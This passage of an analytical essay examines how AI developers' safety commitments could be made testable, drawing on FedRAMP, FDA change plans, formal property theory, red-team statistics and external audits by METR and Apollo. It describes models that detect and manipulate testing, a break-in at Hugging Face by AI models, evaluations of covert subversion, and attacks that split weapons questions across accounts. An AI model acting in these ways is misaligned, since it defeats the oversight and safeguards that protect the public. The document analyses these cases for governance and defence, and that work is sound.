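An update stream would offer weaker assurance for AI, because retraining can change a model's behaviour in unplanned ways, while a software patch may change a few lines of code and leave the tested algorithms unchanged. There is also no list of correct answers to every request a model might receive, so comparisons with a safe reference model under the European code have to rely on benchmarks and judgement.

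### Continuous checks on cloud services

FedRAMP has also been changing how it vets the cloud services themselves. Under the traditional process, a provider describes in writing how it meets each security control, and an assessor checks the controls one by one. By mid-2024, the programme had authorised fewer than 350 services in ten years, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*.

Extensive paperwork did not guarantee that reviewers understood what they were approving. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that FedRAMP authorised a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data although FedRAMP's reviewers were not confident that they could assess the service's security. For years, Microsoft had failed to explain fully how it protected data moving between servers. Companies also hire and pay the outside assessors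 who review them.

In March 2025, the government announced a new process called FedRAMP 20x. It relies on Key Security Indicators, short statements of the security capabilities a provider should have. FedRAMP proposed the first pilot on the premise that software can continuously check most of the security of a simple cloud service. For example, a program can search every hour for staff accounts that lack strong login protection. If a fault appears at a random time and stays until someone finds it, an annual check will find it after six months on average, and an hourly check after 30 minutes.

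The indicators in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) mix results, methods and procedures. One that sounds like a result requires that "the effectiveness of relevant cybersecurity education and training is persistently reviewed". A provider could meet the literal wording by constantly reviewing its training, even if it found that the training taught staff nothing.

FedRAMP's best example of a tested result is a requirement separate from its indicators. In 2025, its messages about an emergency security directive repeatedly failed to reach providers, whose inboxes and ticketing systems were badly maintained. FedRAMP then required providers to receive and address its messages promptly to keep their certification, without setting detailed rules for running an inbox. It now tests them every quarter by sending a message (FedRAMP, 2026). The property is easy to check because the tester can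 create the relevant event just by sending that message. An AI developer's response to alarms might be testable in the same way. Someone could plant a harmless false alert, like the real one OpenAI missed in June 2026, and time how long staff take to act on it.

Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reported an official estimate that authorisation now took about five weeks, down from more than a year. Most of that improvement must have had causes other than 20x, because FedRAMP had by then exceeded its goal of 100 authorisations and only four providers had come through the 20x pilot. FedRAMP (2025) describes two of these causes. It had moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog, and it had narrowed its final reviews to whether agencies had the information they needed to judge the risk.

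Both pilots were small. The first ran from April to September 2025, and in that time FedRAMP received 26 complete submissions and finished reviewing 13. The submissions ranged in quality from extremely high to "terribly confusing". For the second pilot, which tested a higher level of security, FedRAMP (2026) received 14 qualifying submissions. Assessors liked the collaboration but were unsure how deeply and widely they should test. That is a serious gap in a system based on results, because assessors who no longer have a list of controls to work through need another way to know when to stop.

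Full certification opened in August 2026, with classes ranging from A for new entrants to D for the most sensitive systems. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported on 3 November that seven services had Class A certificates and one, from the AI company Perplexity, had Class C. Another 26 had pilot certificates, and nearly 100 products had started the process. FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot Class D late in the year. From January 2027, an independent assessor will have to examine every indicator annually (EconoTimes, *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified*, 2026), so continuous checks will not replace outside assessment.

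FedRAMP concluded from the first pilot that the new approach improved security, but its recaps of the two pilots include no figures on breaches or faults found. The results so far show that companies can supply this kind of evidence and that reviewers can use it, but not that the certified services are safer.

The indicators have also changed. In September 2025, FedRAMP's *RFC-0014 Phase Two Key Security Indicators* proposed changes to those that had proved "ineffective, unclear, or insufficient". The version history in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2025) lists four releases between 18 November and 29 December. FedRAMP labelled two of them as containing no material changes and said that the last reworded many indicators and retired some. Its current rules include a dated changelog for each rule. AI developers could copy this practice with little effort, and it would make undisclosed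 revisions much harder.

OpenAI's ChatGPT has a pilot Class C certificate, and Anthropic has a product going through certification. These certificates concern the security of the companies' cloud services. A program can check whether a server's settings are correct, but it cannot determine from a model's weights whether the model would help a terrorist.

### Approving future changes together with their tests

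The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to AI medical software in advance. Normally, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to an authorised device needs a new review. Since December 2022, federal law has explicitly let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another review each time.

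In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for three things in such a plan. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make. It explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release each new version, including the results each version must achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination. A version that fails its tests is not released under the plan, and a change outside the plan may need a new review.

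The plan for a hypothetical program that detects strokes on brain scans might let the manufacturer retrain it with images from new scanners, provided the manufacturer can be confident that it still detects at least 90 per cent of strokes. The manufacturer tests each version on 400 scans from patients who had strokes. A version that detects 372 of them, or 93 per cent, passes because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 90.5 to 95.5 per cent. A version that detects 364, or 91 per cent, fails because its interval starts at about 88.2 per cent. The plan would also need to limit false alarms, because a program that reported a stroke on every scan would detect all 400 strokes.

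The law also stops small losses from adding up unnoticed, as a fixed baseline does for AI risk. Manufacturers can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the new one must be compared with the version the FDA originally cleared or approved.

A change control plan works because medical software has a defined use and doctors can usually find out whether the patient had the disease. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA gave the example of software that monitors patients in intensive care. An agreed plan could cover changes that reduce false alarms, but a claim to predict a patient's deterioration would go beyond it. Frontier developers train new models largely to gain new abilities, so a plan that excluded those would exclude most of what they do. They also cannot collect 400 examples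 of a catastrophe to test against.

They could still write such a plan for a safeguard. For a classifier against biological weapons requests, the plan might permit retraining on newly discovered jailbreaks. Each new version would have to block a stated share of attacks in a test set its trainers had never seen, without blocking too many biology students. An outside body would have to keep adding recent attacks to the test set, or the classifier would end up reliable only under test conditions, as the Volkswagens' emissions controls were.

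## When evidence can prove a stated property false

A test can show that a safeguard has failed only if the developer has said what counts as failure. In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists worked out which statements about a running system could be refuted by a record of its behaviour. Their answer applies fairly well to safety frameworks, which contain some statements that no such record could refute.

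### What must never happen and what must happen eventually

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided the properties a programmer might want to prove into two types. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. One of his examples was a buffer, where one process leaves messages for another to collect. "The sender never puts a message into a full buffer" is a safety property. "Every message is eventually collected" would be a liveness property. A safety property doesn't have to involve danger, so a promise never to publish reports on a Friday would also be one. An invariant is a safety property too, because it rules out any state in which it is false.

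Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction precise. They treated a run of a system as an endless sequence of states. If *P* is a property that each run either satisfies or breaks, then:

- *P* is a safety property if every run that breaks it reaches a point after which no continuation could satisfy it.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite record, whatever it contains, has some continuation that would satisfy it.

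If a developer promises that nobody will steal its weights, a single theft breaks the promise, and nothing the developer does later can make it true. If it promises that its models will eventually be hard to jailbreak, it can fail for ten years and still say that it will succeed in the eleventh. Alpern and Schneider make the same general point about promises that something will eventually happen.

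A deadline makes it possible to prove that a promise was broken. Henzinger (1992) observed in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that a promise that something good will happen within a fixed time has many characteristics of a safety property. Google's promise of a report on each significant new model had no deadline, so its critics could not prove a breach in March 2025.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, OpenAI has undertaken to halt development at its "Critical" threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. The safety part is that no development happens before OpenAI specifies the safeguards, and the liveness part is that it eventually specifies them. A record can refute only the safety part, but that is the part that protects the public, and OpenAI has commercial reasons to fulfil the liveness part.

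The definitions assume an observer who sees every state of the system. If a thief copies the weights and leaves no trace, the developer has broken its promise at an exact moment, but only the thief knows it. Writing a commitment as a safety property makes it possible to refute, but only if someone observes the violation.

### Sorting the sentences in one framework

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy contains sentences of several kinds. The table asks what record would refute each.

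| What Anthropic writes | Record that would refute it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| It will not impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly | One such contract | Safety |
| It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Six months without a report | Safety, because of the deadline |
| It will publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed | No analysis by day 31 | Safety, but only the company knows when the 30 days began |
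| It will keep to the safeguards in its Risk Reports, or track and report noteworthy deviations | A noteworthy deviation that the next report leaves out | Safety, but someone has to judge what is noteworthy |
| It will "work toward" a practice of public external review | None | Liveness at most |
| It expects to keep meeting its recommended standard on weapons that novices could make | None, because a failure would only make the forecast wrong | A forecast |

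The sentence on non-disparagement is probably the easiest to test. A single contract that violated it would prove it false, and the evidence could become public because Anthropic says that no such clause will stop people from disclosing its existence. The aim of external review also has a firmer minimum requirement. Anthropic must obtain a full review whenever a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need. However, people within the company's governance decide whether both conditions apply.

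Most of the sentences that records could prove false are about documents and contracts. The sentences about catastrophic harm are mostly forecasts or recommendations. The main exception is the promise to keep classifiers at least as robust as the first ones, which records could prove false if Anthropic said how it measures robustness.

### Promises that no single run can test

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) studies promises about how different runs of a system relate to one another. One example is a promise that a computer will keep secrets from users without clearance. A transcript of one session can show nothing wrong even if the system leaks. A pair of sessions can prove the leak if they looked the same to the user at the start but then differed because of the secret.

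A promise that novices will not become "more likely" to cause a catastrophe is also a comparison. To test it, researchers have to compare novices who use the model with a second group who attempt the same task without it, because they cannot tell from a log of a novice getting detailed instructions whether that novice would have failed otherwise. The need for a second group makes these studies slow and expensive.

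Some breaches are visible only across several runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into several shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. The system may output a share in any one run but must never output all of them across its runs. Similarly, a person could divide a question about weapons into ten harmless-looking ones and ask each from a different account. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time could correctly pass all ten, and an inspector who sampled the logs one conversation at a time would also find nothing wrong.

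No finite set of observations can refute a limit on the average response time over all of a system's runs, because enough quick responses later could always bring the average down. By contrast, one response that takes too long refutes a limit on the longest response time. A developer that promises a low average rate of successful jailbreaks can make the promise refutable by naming a period, such as each calendar quarter, because later results can't change a quarter's average once it ends.

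Clarkson and Schneider also show that removing behaviours from a system can break a promise of secrecy. In their example, a program may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs reveal nothing about the secret. A version that always outputs the secret bit does only what the original was allowed to do, but it reveals the secret. Similarly, a chatbot might respond to guesses about a weapon's design with either a refusal or a stock reply, whether or not the guess is right. If an update makes it refuse only the correct guesses, the old version could still have given each reply, but anyone who makes enough guesses can learn the design. A developer that checks the update one reply at a time would miss the leak.

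### What 3,000 clean trials establish

Many promises about safeguards are really about how often they fail. Imagine that a red team makes 3,000 attempts to get past a classifier and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰.

This equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.001, so the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such attempts would succeed. For any large number of clean trials *n*, the limit is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

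A limit of 1 in 1,000 still allows 10,000 failures over ten million requests of the same kind. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. To lower the limit to one expected failure in ten million requests, the red team would need about 30 million attempts without a success.

It takes much less evidence to refute a promised rate than to support one. If the developer promises a rate below 1 in 1,000, one success in 3,000 attempts does not refute the promise, because a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would produce about three on average. Seven or more would occur only about 3 per cent of the time at that rate. The developer could therefore state that seven successes would refute its promise, and it should do so before the test, when it has no reason to dismiss that result as bad luck.

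Aircraft engineers have long faced this problem. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that catastrophic failures of an airliner must be rarer than about one in a billion flying hours. Showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. If engineers know nothing else about a system, *n* hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another *n* hours without one.

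Engineers can test less because they examine how the aircraft's systems work. If that makes them 95 per cent confident that a system has no faults, then *n* hours of testing without a failure support a prediction of about 10*n* more. They can also start with a small fleet and use each year's experience to justify the next year's operation. Bloomfield and Rushby think that nobody currently understands machine-learning systems well enough to claim such confidence. If so, an AI developer has to rely almost entirely on the number of tests, which cannot support claims of very low failure rates.

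They prefer to put simpler, well-understood components around the AI. For example, a conventional navigation system can take over if an AI-controlled drone is about to leave its permitted airspace. This could help with a promise that no model will reach a computer it isn't authorized to use, because developers can enforce much of that with ordinary network controls. It helps less with a promise about weapons, because the guard is a classifier, which is also a machine-learning system and needs the same kind of evidence as the model it guards.

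### Why attackers and updates undermine the limit

The limit of 1 in 1,000 applies only if future attempts resemble the ones in the test. Bloomfield and Rushby say that even for ordinary software, this requires testers to draw their cases at random from realistic conditions of use and judge each result correctly, and the future to be like the past. They name software updates and exposure to security threats among the things that could make the future different.

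Attackers look for an attempt that works rather than choosing attempts at random. If the red team's 3,000 attempts missed a phrasing, somebody may find it later and post it online. If 5,000 people then use it and it works nine times in ten, the classifier fails 4,500 times. The red team's estimate could still have been accurate for the attempts it sampled.

The attempts in the test may not be independent either. Perhaps 30 testers made 100 attempts each, and each tester tried only variations of one idea. In the worst case, each tester's variations all succeed or all fail, and the test amounts to 30 trials instead of 3,000. The 95 per cent limit is then about 1 in 10.

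A retrained model or a new classifier starts with no trials, and good reasons to expect it to behave like the old one do not add any. The number of trials is even less reliable as evidence when models can recognise a test. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that it will keep meeting its standard on sabotage by AI systems, partly because those systems may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

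### Giving each claim a measurement that could refute it

Developers of self-driving cars also have to make claims about software that they update often and use in a changing world. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires them to monitor their safety cases with safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to repair the safety case.

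By this definition, many useful numbers are not safety performance indicators. A car's smoothness on corners matters to passengers but may have no bearing on any safety claim. If a camera misses 1 per cent of objects, whether that is acceptable depends on what the car's other sensors catch. Similarly, the number of jailbreaks that outsiders report each month is not a safety performance indicator until the developer states which claim it tests and how many reports would refute that claim.

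Not every incident refutes a claim. If the safety case allows one incident of a certain kind per 100 million kilometres, a single car's incident might be within that allowance. Koopman and Kane point out that the developer has to look at the whole fleet's record to know whether it is.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of an indicator that can warn a developer of trouble before anyone is hurt. A car must not hit pedestrians, and a lesser claim in its safety case might be that it stays at least a metre away from them. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty. If the whole fleet does, the system or the argument for its safety is probably wrong.

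According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), UL 4600 does not let developers rely only on indicators that count past accidents. Developers must also link the data to the system version that produced it and consider whether a software update calls for new indicators. An AI developer under similar rules could not cite last year's red-team results as evidence about this year's model.

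### Stating the doubts in advance

An indicator covers only a doubt that somebody thought of. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a safety case a defeater, and Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) asks them to search for defeaters systematically and record the ones they have answered. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that engineers often do this only implicitly, because they all question their own arguments as they work. A reader of the finished case then cannot tell which doubts they considered.

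*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater. Applied to the claim that a classifier keeps novices from getting help with a biological weapon, they might be:

- Rebutting, a reason to think the claim is false. For example, someone is selling a working jailbreak online.
- Undermining, a reason to distrust the evidence. For example, the red team worked only in English.
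- Undercutting, a reason why good evidence might not support the claim. For example, no tester got a complete set of instructions, but novices could combine partial answers from several accounts.

The developer can check for each of these by searching for jailbreaks on sale, testing in other languages, and looking for groups of accounts that ask related questions. Publishing the defeaters would also let outsiders see which possibilities the developer had missed.

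People who want their product to be safe enough to sell are poor judges of which doubts are serious. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that Assurance 2.0 therefore also uses counter-cases, in which someone argues that the system is unsafe and the developer has to answer. Some doubts will remain, and the safety case should state them.

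### A testable version of the "strong argument"

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, either by using its products or by stealing its weights. The sentence does not specify who decides whether the argument is strong, how large an increase is significant, or when the argument has to hold. Even a catastrophe might not prove that the developer had failed to make a strong argument, because the developer could reply that its argument had been strong and that the attacker would probably have succeeded anyway.

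The table gives one possible replacement for the part about chemical and biological weapons. The numbers are invented, and a real developer would need to choose its own.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every model that we cannot show to be below our threshold for chemical and biological weapons, in our products and inside the company, except for people whose exemptions we have recorded |
| Moments | From the model's first internal use until we withdraw it, including during upgrades |
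| Bound | Nobody gets usable answers to five or more of 20 secret questions in under 100 hours of work |
| Measurement | Every quarter, an outside body gives 30 new testers 100 hours each and a list of all publicly known jailbreaks; independent biologists grade the answers |
| Refuting observation | A tester or user beats the limit; the model runs without its safeguards for anyone not exempt; a copy of the weights appears outside our registered systems; or a quarter ends without a test |
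| Recheck | A result lapses when we change the model, its safeguards or its tools, and the new version must pass before anyone but the testers uses it |
| Consequence | We close the affected access within 24 hours, reopen it only after a new test, and publish an account within 30 days |

Anthropic lets some trusted users work without the classifiers, so the commitment would be false from the first day if it had no exemptions.

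The bound applies even to the best attacker, so a single success with less effort than it specifies proves it false. The bound allows for a jailbreak that takes a year to find, but if the finder posts it online, the next user may succeed in minutes. The commitment therefore fails when an attack becomes easy, which is also when the attack is most dangerous.

The outside body would make the comparison with a world without the model when it chose the questions. Before the first test, it would give a control group of novices the tools available in 2023 and keep only the questions they could not answer in 100 hours. It would need to repeat this expensive comparison only when it added new questions.

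A missed test counts as a breach because the developer could otherwise keep its promise by not testing. The other observations that would prove the property false cover cases the quarterly test would miss, such as an hour without safeguards during an upgrade.

Passing the test would establish much less than failing it. If none of the 30 testers beats the limit, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 10 similar testers would beat it. Lowering that bound to 1 in 100 would take about 300 testers and 30,000 hours of work each time the test is run. The developer could learn more from the same testers by watching for smaller successes. If anyone gets two usable answers, it could start repairs before someone gets five, much as the one-metre buffer warns of a collision.

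If a developer retrains a classifier whenever it learns of a new attack, a full test after each change would be too slow, because the old version would stay exposed during testing. The rule might allow an urgent repair to go live after an automated attack system tries to defeat it, with a full test within a month. This creates a gap in the evidence, so the developer should list the kinds of repair that qualify. Even a repair that only makes the model refuse more often needs some testing, as the example of the chatbot and the correct guesses shows.

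Anthropic refuses to make guarantees against attackers who keep adapting, and it could reasonably object that this commitment is such a guarantee. Attackers would sometimes cause the developer to break it, though less often if the developer sets the limit well below what its safeguards now withstand. If experts currently need 1,000 hours to get past the safeguards, a promise of 100 leaves room for attacks to improve. Karnofsky's warning about rigid promises still applies to the penalty for breaking the commitment. The graders should not work for the developer, because a rule that closes a popular product within 24 hours gives everyone involved a reason to find that an answer was not quite "usable".

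### What the rewritten promise leaves out

The original sentence covers any catastrophic harm that an individual or small team might cause, while the replacement covers only 20 questions and a few events. A model could encourage a novice who was about to give up, or spot the mistake in a photograph of a failed experiment, without answering any of the listed questions. The testers also work alone, whereas members of a small team could share what they learned. Letting some testers work in groups, with several accounts each, would help close this second gap.

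Ratiu and colleagues describe this as a basic limit of safety performance indicators. If an indicator crosses its threshold, its claim is false, but the claim can also be false while the indicator stays within its threshold. They list 11 ways a set of indicators might be inadequate. One is that no set can be sufficient for a complex system in a changing world, and another is that warnings may come too late to act on.

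The proposed remedy is to monitor the indicators themselves, for example by raising an alarm whenever the system causes a serious loss that none of the lower-level indicators predicted. For weapons, waiting for a loss would be unacceptable, so the developer would have to use near misses. Each time it banned an account for dangerous work, it could check whether the user had got help that the 20 questions did not cover, and the outside body would add a question if so. This check would miss users whom the developer did not notice.

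A developer that has to pass a test also has less reason to think about dangers the test doesn't cover, whereas one that has to make a strong argument must at least consider how else a novice might get help. A two-layer commitment, with the original sentence as the fixed promise and the test beneath it, would reduce this problem. If the developer also published its unanswered defeaters, readers could see which doubts remained after it passed the test.

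Pressure to do well on the test may be harder to manage. Staff whose product depends on the result will work on whatever improves that result, even if nobody intends to cheat. They might train the classifier to recognise the subjects they think are on the list, or make the model refuse almost anything about biology. The developer might also press for a narrower definition of a "usable" answer. An outside body can limit this by keeping the questions secret, choosing the testers itself, and measuring how often the model refuses harmless questions.

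Secret questions leak, though, and developers learn from the attacks that testers try, so the outside body would also have to replace the questions regularly. But if it changes all 20 at once, nobody can tell whether a better result comes from a safer model or easier questions. It could keep ten questions for a year and replace the other ten every quarter. If the model improved on the old questions but not on the new ones, the developer would probably have been training for the test.

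## What auditors and regulators can check now

A refuting observation helps only if someone is in a position to make it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's 186-page document, adds that Anthropic also raised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". Running a classifier is a method, and methods are supposed to be easy to check, but the people with the best access to the systems still missed the gap for most of a year.

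An auditor could look for such gaps by comparing the number of requests a company's models answered with the number the classifier scored. If the models answered ten million requests yesterday and the classifier scored nine million, one million went unscored, and those from users without recorded exemptions are gaps. The comparison is simple, but an outsider can't make it unless the company provides both numbers.

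### Anthropic's two outside reviews

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic commits to two kinds of outside review. One is a review that it commissions from a third party about once a year to examine whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer could check whether a Risk Report appeared within six months, whether at least 200 employees received the unredacted version, and whether the company investigated staff complaints. This review leaves out substantive outcomes, so the reviewer would have no reason to object if a broken test made the report's conclusion wrong.

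External reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports assess whether each report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is strong, and they explain where they disagree. They also judge the redactions in the public version. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of submitting it to its board and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. At least one reviewer sees each section, with nothing removed except for legal reasons. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

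This kind of review suits the policy's recommendation that developers make a strong argument for safety, because a reviewer can show that an argument is weak without having to show that anyone is in danger.

The company's duty to obtain a full external review depends on its own finding that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research. If it wrongly found that a model was below the threshold, it would not have to obtain the review most likely to expose the mistake. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can prevent this, because since April 2026 it has had the power to request a review of any Risk Report.

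### What the published reviews found

Anthropic has sought outside reviews before being required to, and METR has published several of them. METR could see much more information in some reviews than in others.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report from August. Reviewers with only a company's report can find bad reasoning, but they have to take the facts on trust. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A right of veto matters even when a company doesn't use it, because readers can't be sure they are seeing every review.

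METR had more evidence for other reviews. In a 2025 pilot, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026), and in May it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report (METR, 2026). Both times, METR wrote a second version of its review to cover changes that Anthropic was planning, and expected the company to update its public report to match.

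The February report shows what a review of reasoning can reveal. Anthropic had judged the risk from automated research to be very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR explains that the model had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. A reviewer checking only procedure could have confirmed that Anthropic had made and published an assessment without asking how many people's opinions it depended on.

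METR had much deeper access for the work it published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent more than eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR partly disagreed with the company. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

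*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic said in public and in private about how much AI was speeding up its research. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

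The public sentence was defensible, but it omitted how close the company thought it was to doubled progress, which is one of the conditions in the policy's threshold for automated research. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the difference, which is a good argument for letting outsiders read the private version.

Even with this access, METR could not establish whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval includes 2, the growth rate could have either more than doubled or less than doubled. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

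A developer could decide in advance how to handle such a case. If a threshold of 2 counted as crossed once the interval included 2, Anthropic would have met this part of the threshold. If the whole interval had to lie above 2, the company would have been well short. With the same number and the same data, the first rule makes the developer bear the uncertainty that the second leaves with the public.

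Readers cannot check METR's conclusions for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions in late November, White (2026) replied for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that it could not give the committee the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

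### Evaluators inside the companies

A review every few months is poorly suited to checking a promise that has to hold at every moment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests run shortly before a model's release could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every deployment.

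One response is to audit the whole company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and described how it used and monitored AI internally. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, rather than tied to model releases. METR could disclose only the non-public information that each company approved.

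Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company alongside its staff, come closer to continuous auditing. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's September 2026 pledge that such evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access" and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

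*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of the six METR researchers' access to Anthropic. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

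METR published its November assessment under earlier terms that were more favourable to Anthropic and let it redact anything non-public, so it is too early to tell how much more the public will learn under the new terms.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Three of the agreements are narrower than Anthropic's arrangement with METR in ways that affect what the assessors can verify. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes OpenAI's description of each assessor's task.

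| Assessor | What it examines | Scope and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with a later assessment of monitoring planned | Sets its own priorities within that run |
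| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December; a public report that covers only released models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will also publish findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the nonprofit's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish results about it. The models that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased one. If Transluce found early signs of a similar problem in an internal model, it could include them in the full report it gives to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but could not publish them.

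According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo Research may speak freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance, though it can ask to speak to others. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out to NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

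Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits essential. That right at least lets readers tell whether Apollo looked and found nothing or was unable to look.

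### Four claims that an evaluator could refute

OpenAI has asked Apollo Research to assess four claims, which Mowshowitz reproduces. The claims are unusually close to the property commitments an auditor would want, but OpenAI posed them as questions for a pilot and has not promised that they are true.

The easiest claim to refute is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". A single attempt in the records would disprove it, if OpenAI kept the records and Apollo can recognise an attempt. A single counterexample would also disprove the claim that "strong evaluations and red teaming" do not bring out subversion. Finding none would be weaker evidence for this claim than for the first, because the tests may not have been strong enough.

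To check the claim that training did not encourage subversion, Apollo would have to look at what the training rewarded, because a log of a model misbehaving would not show that training was responsible. Apollo will have access to selected training data and to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

The remaining claim is that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. If no model has attempted subversion, this claim has not been tested. Apollo could test it by training a small model to get round its controls and checking whether OpenAI's monitors detect the attempt.

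### Whether the evaluators are independent

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges suggests that an accountant with such ties would often have to decline the audit.

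Anthropic's standard for external reviewers is less strict than that. It excludes people with a financial interest in the company and people with family, romantic or household ties to anyone there, but it allows friendships. The field is small enough that a ban on friendships might exclude most people with the necessary expertise.

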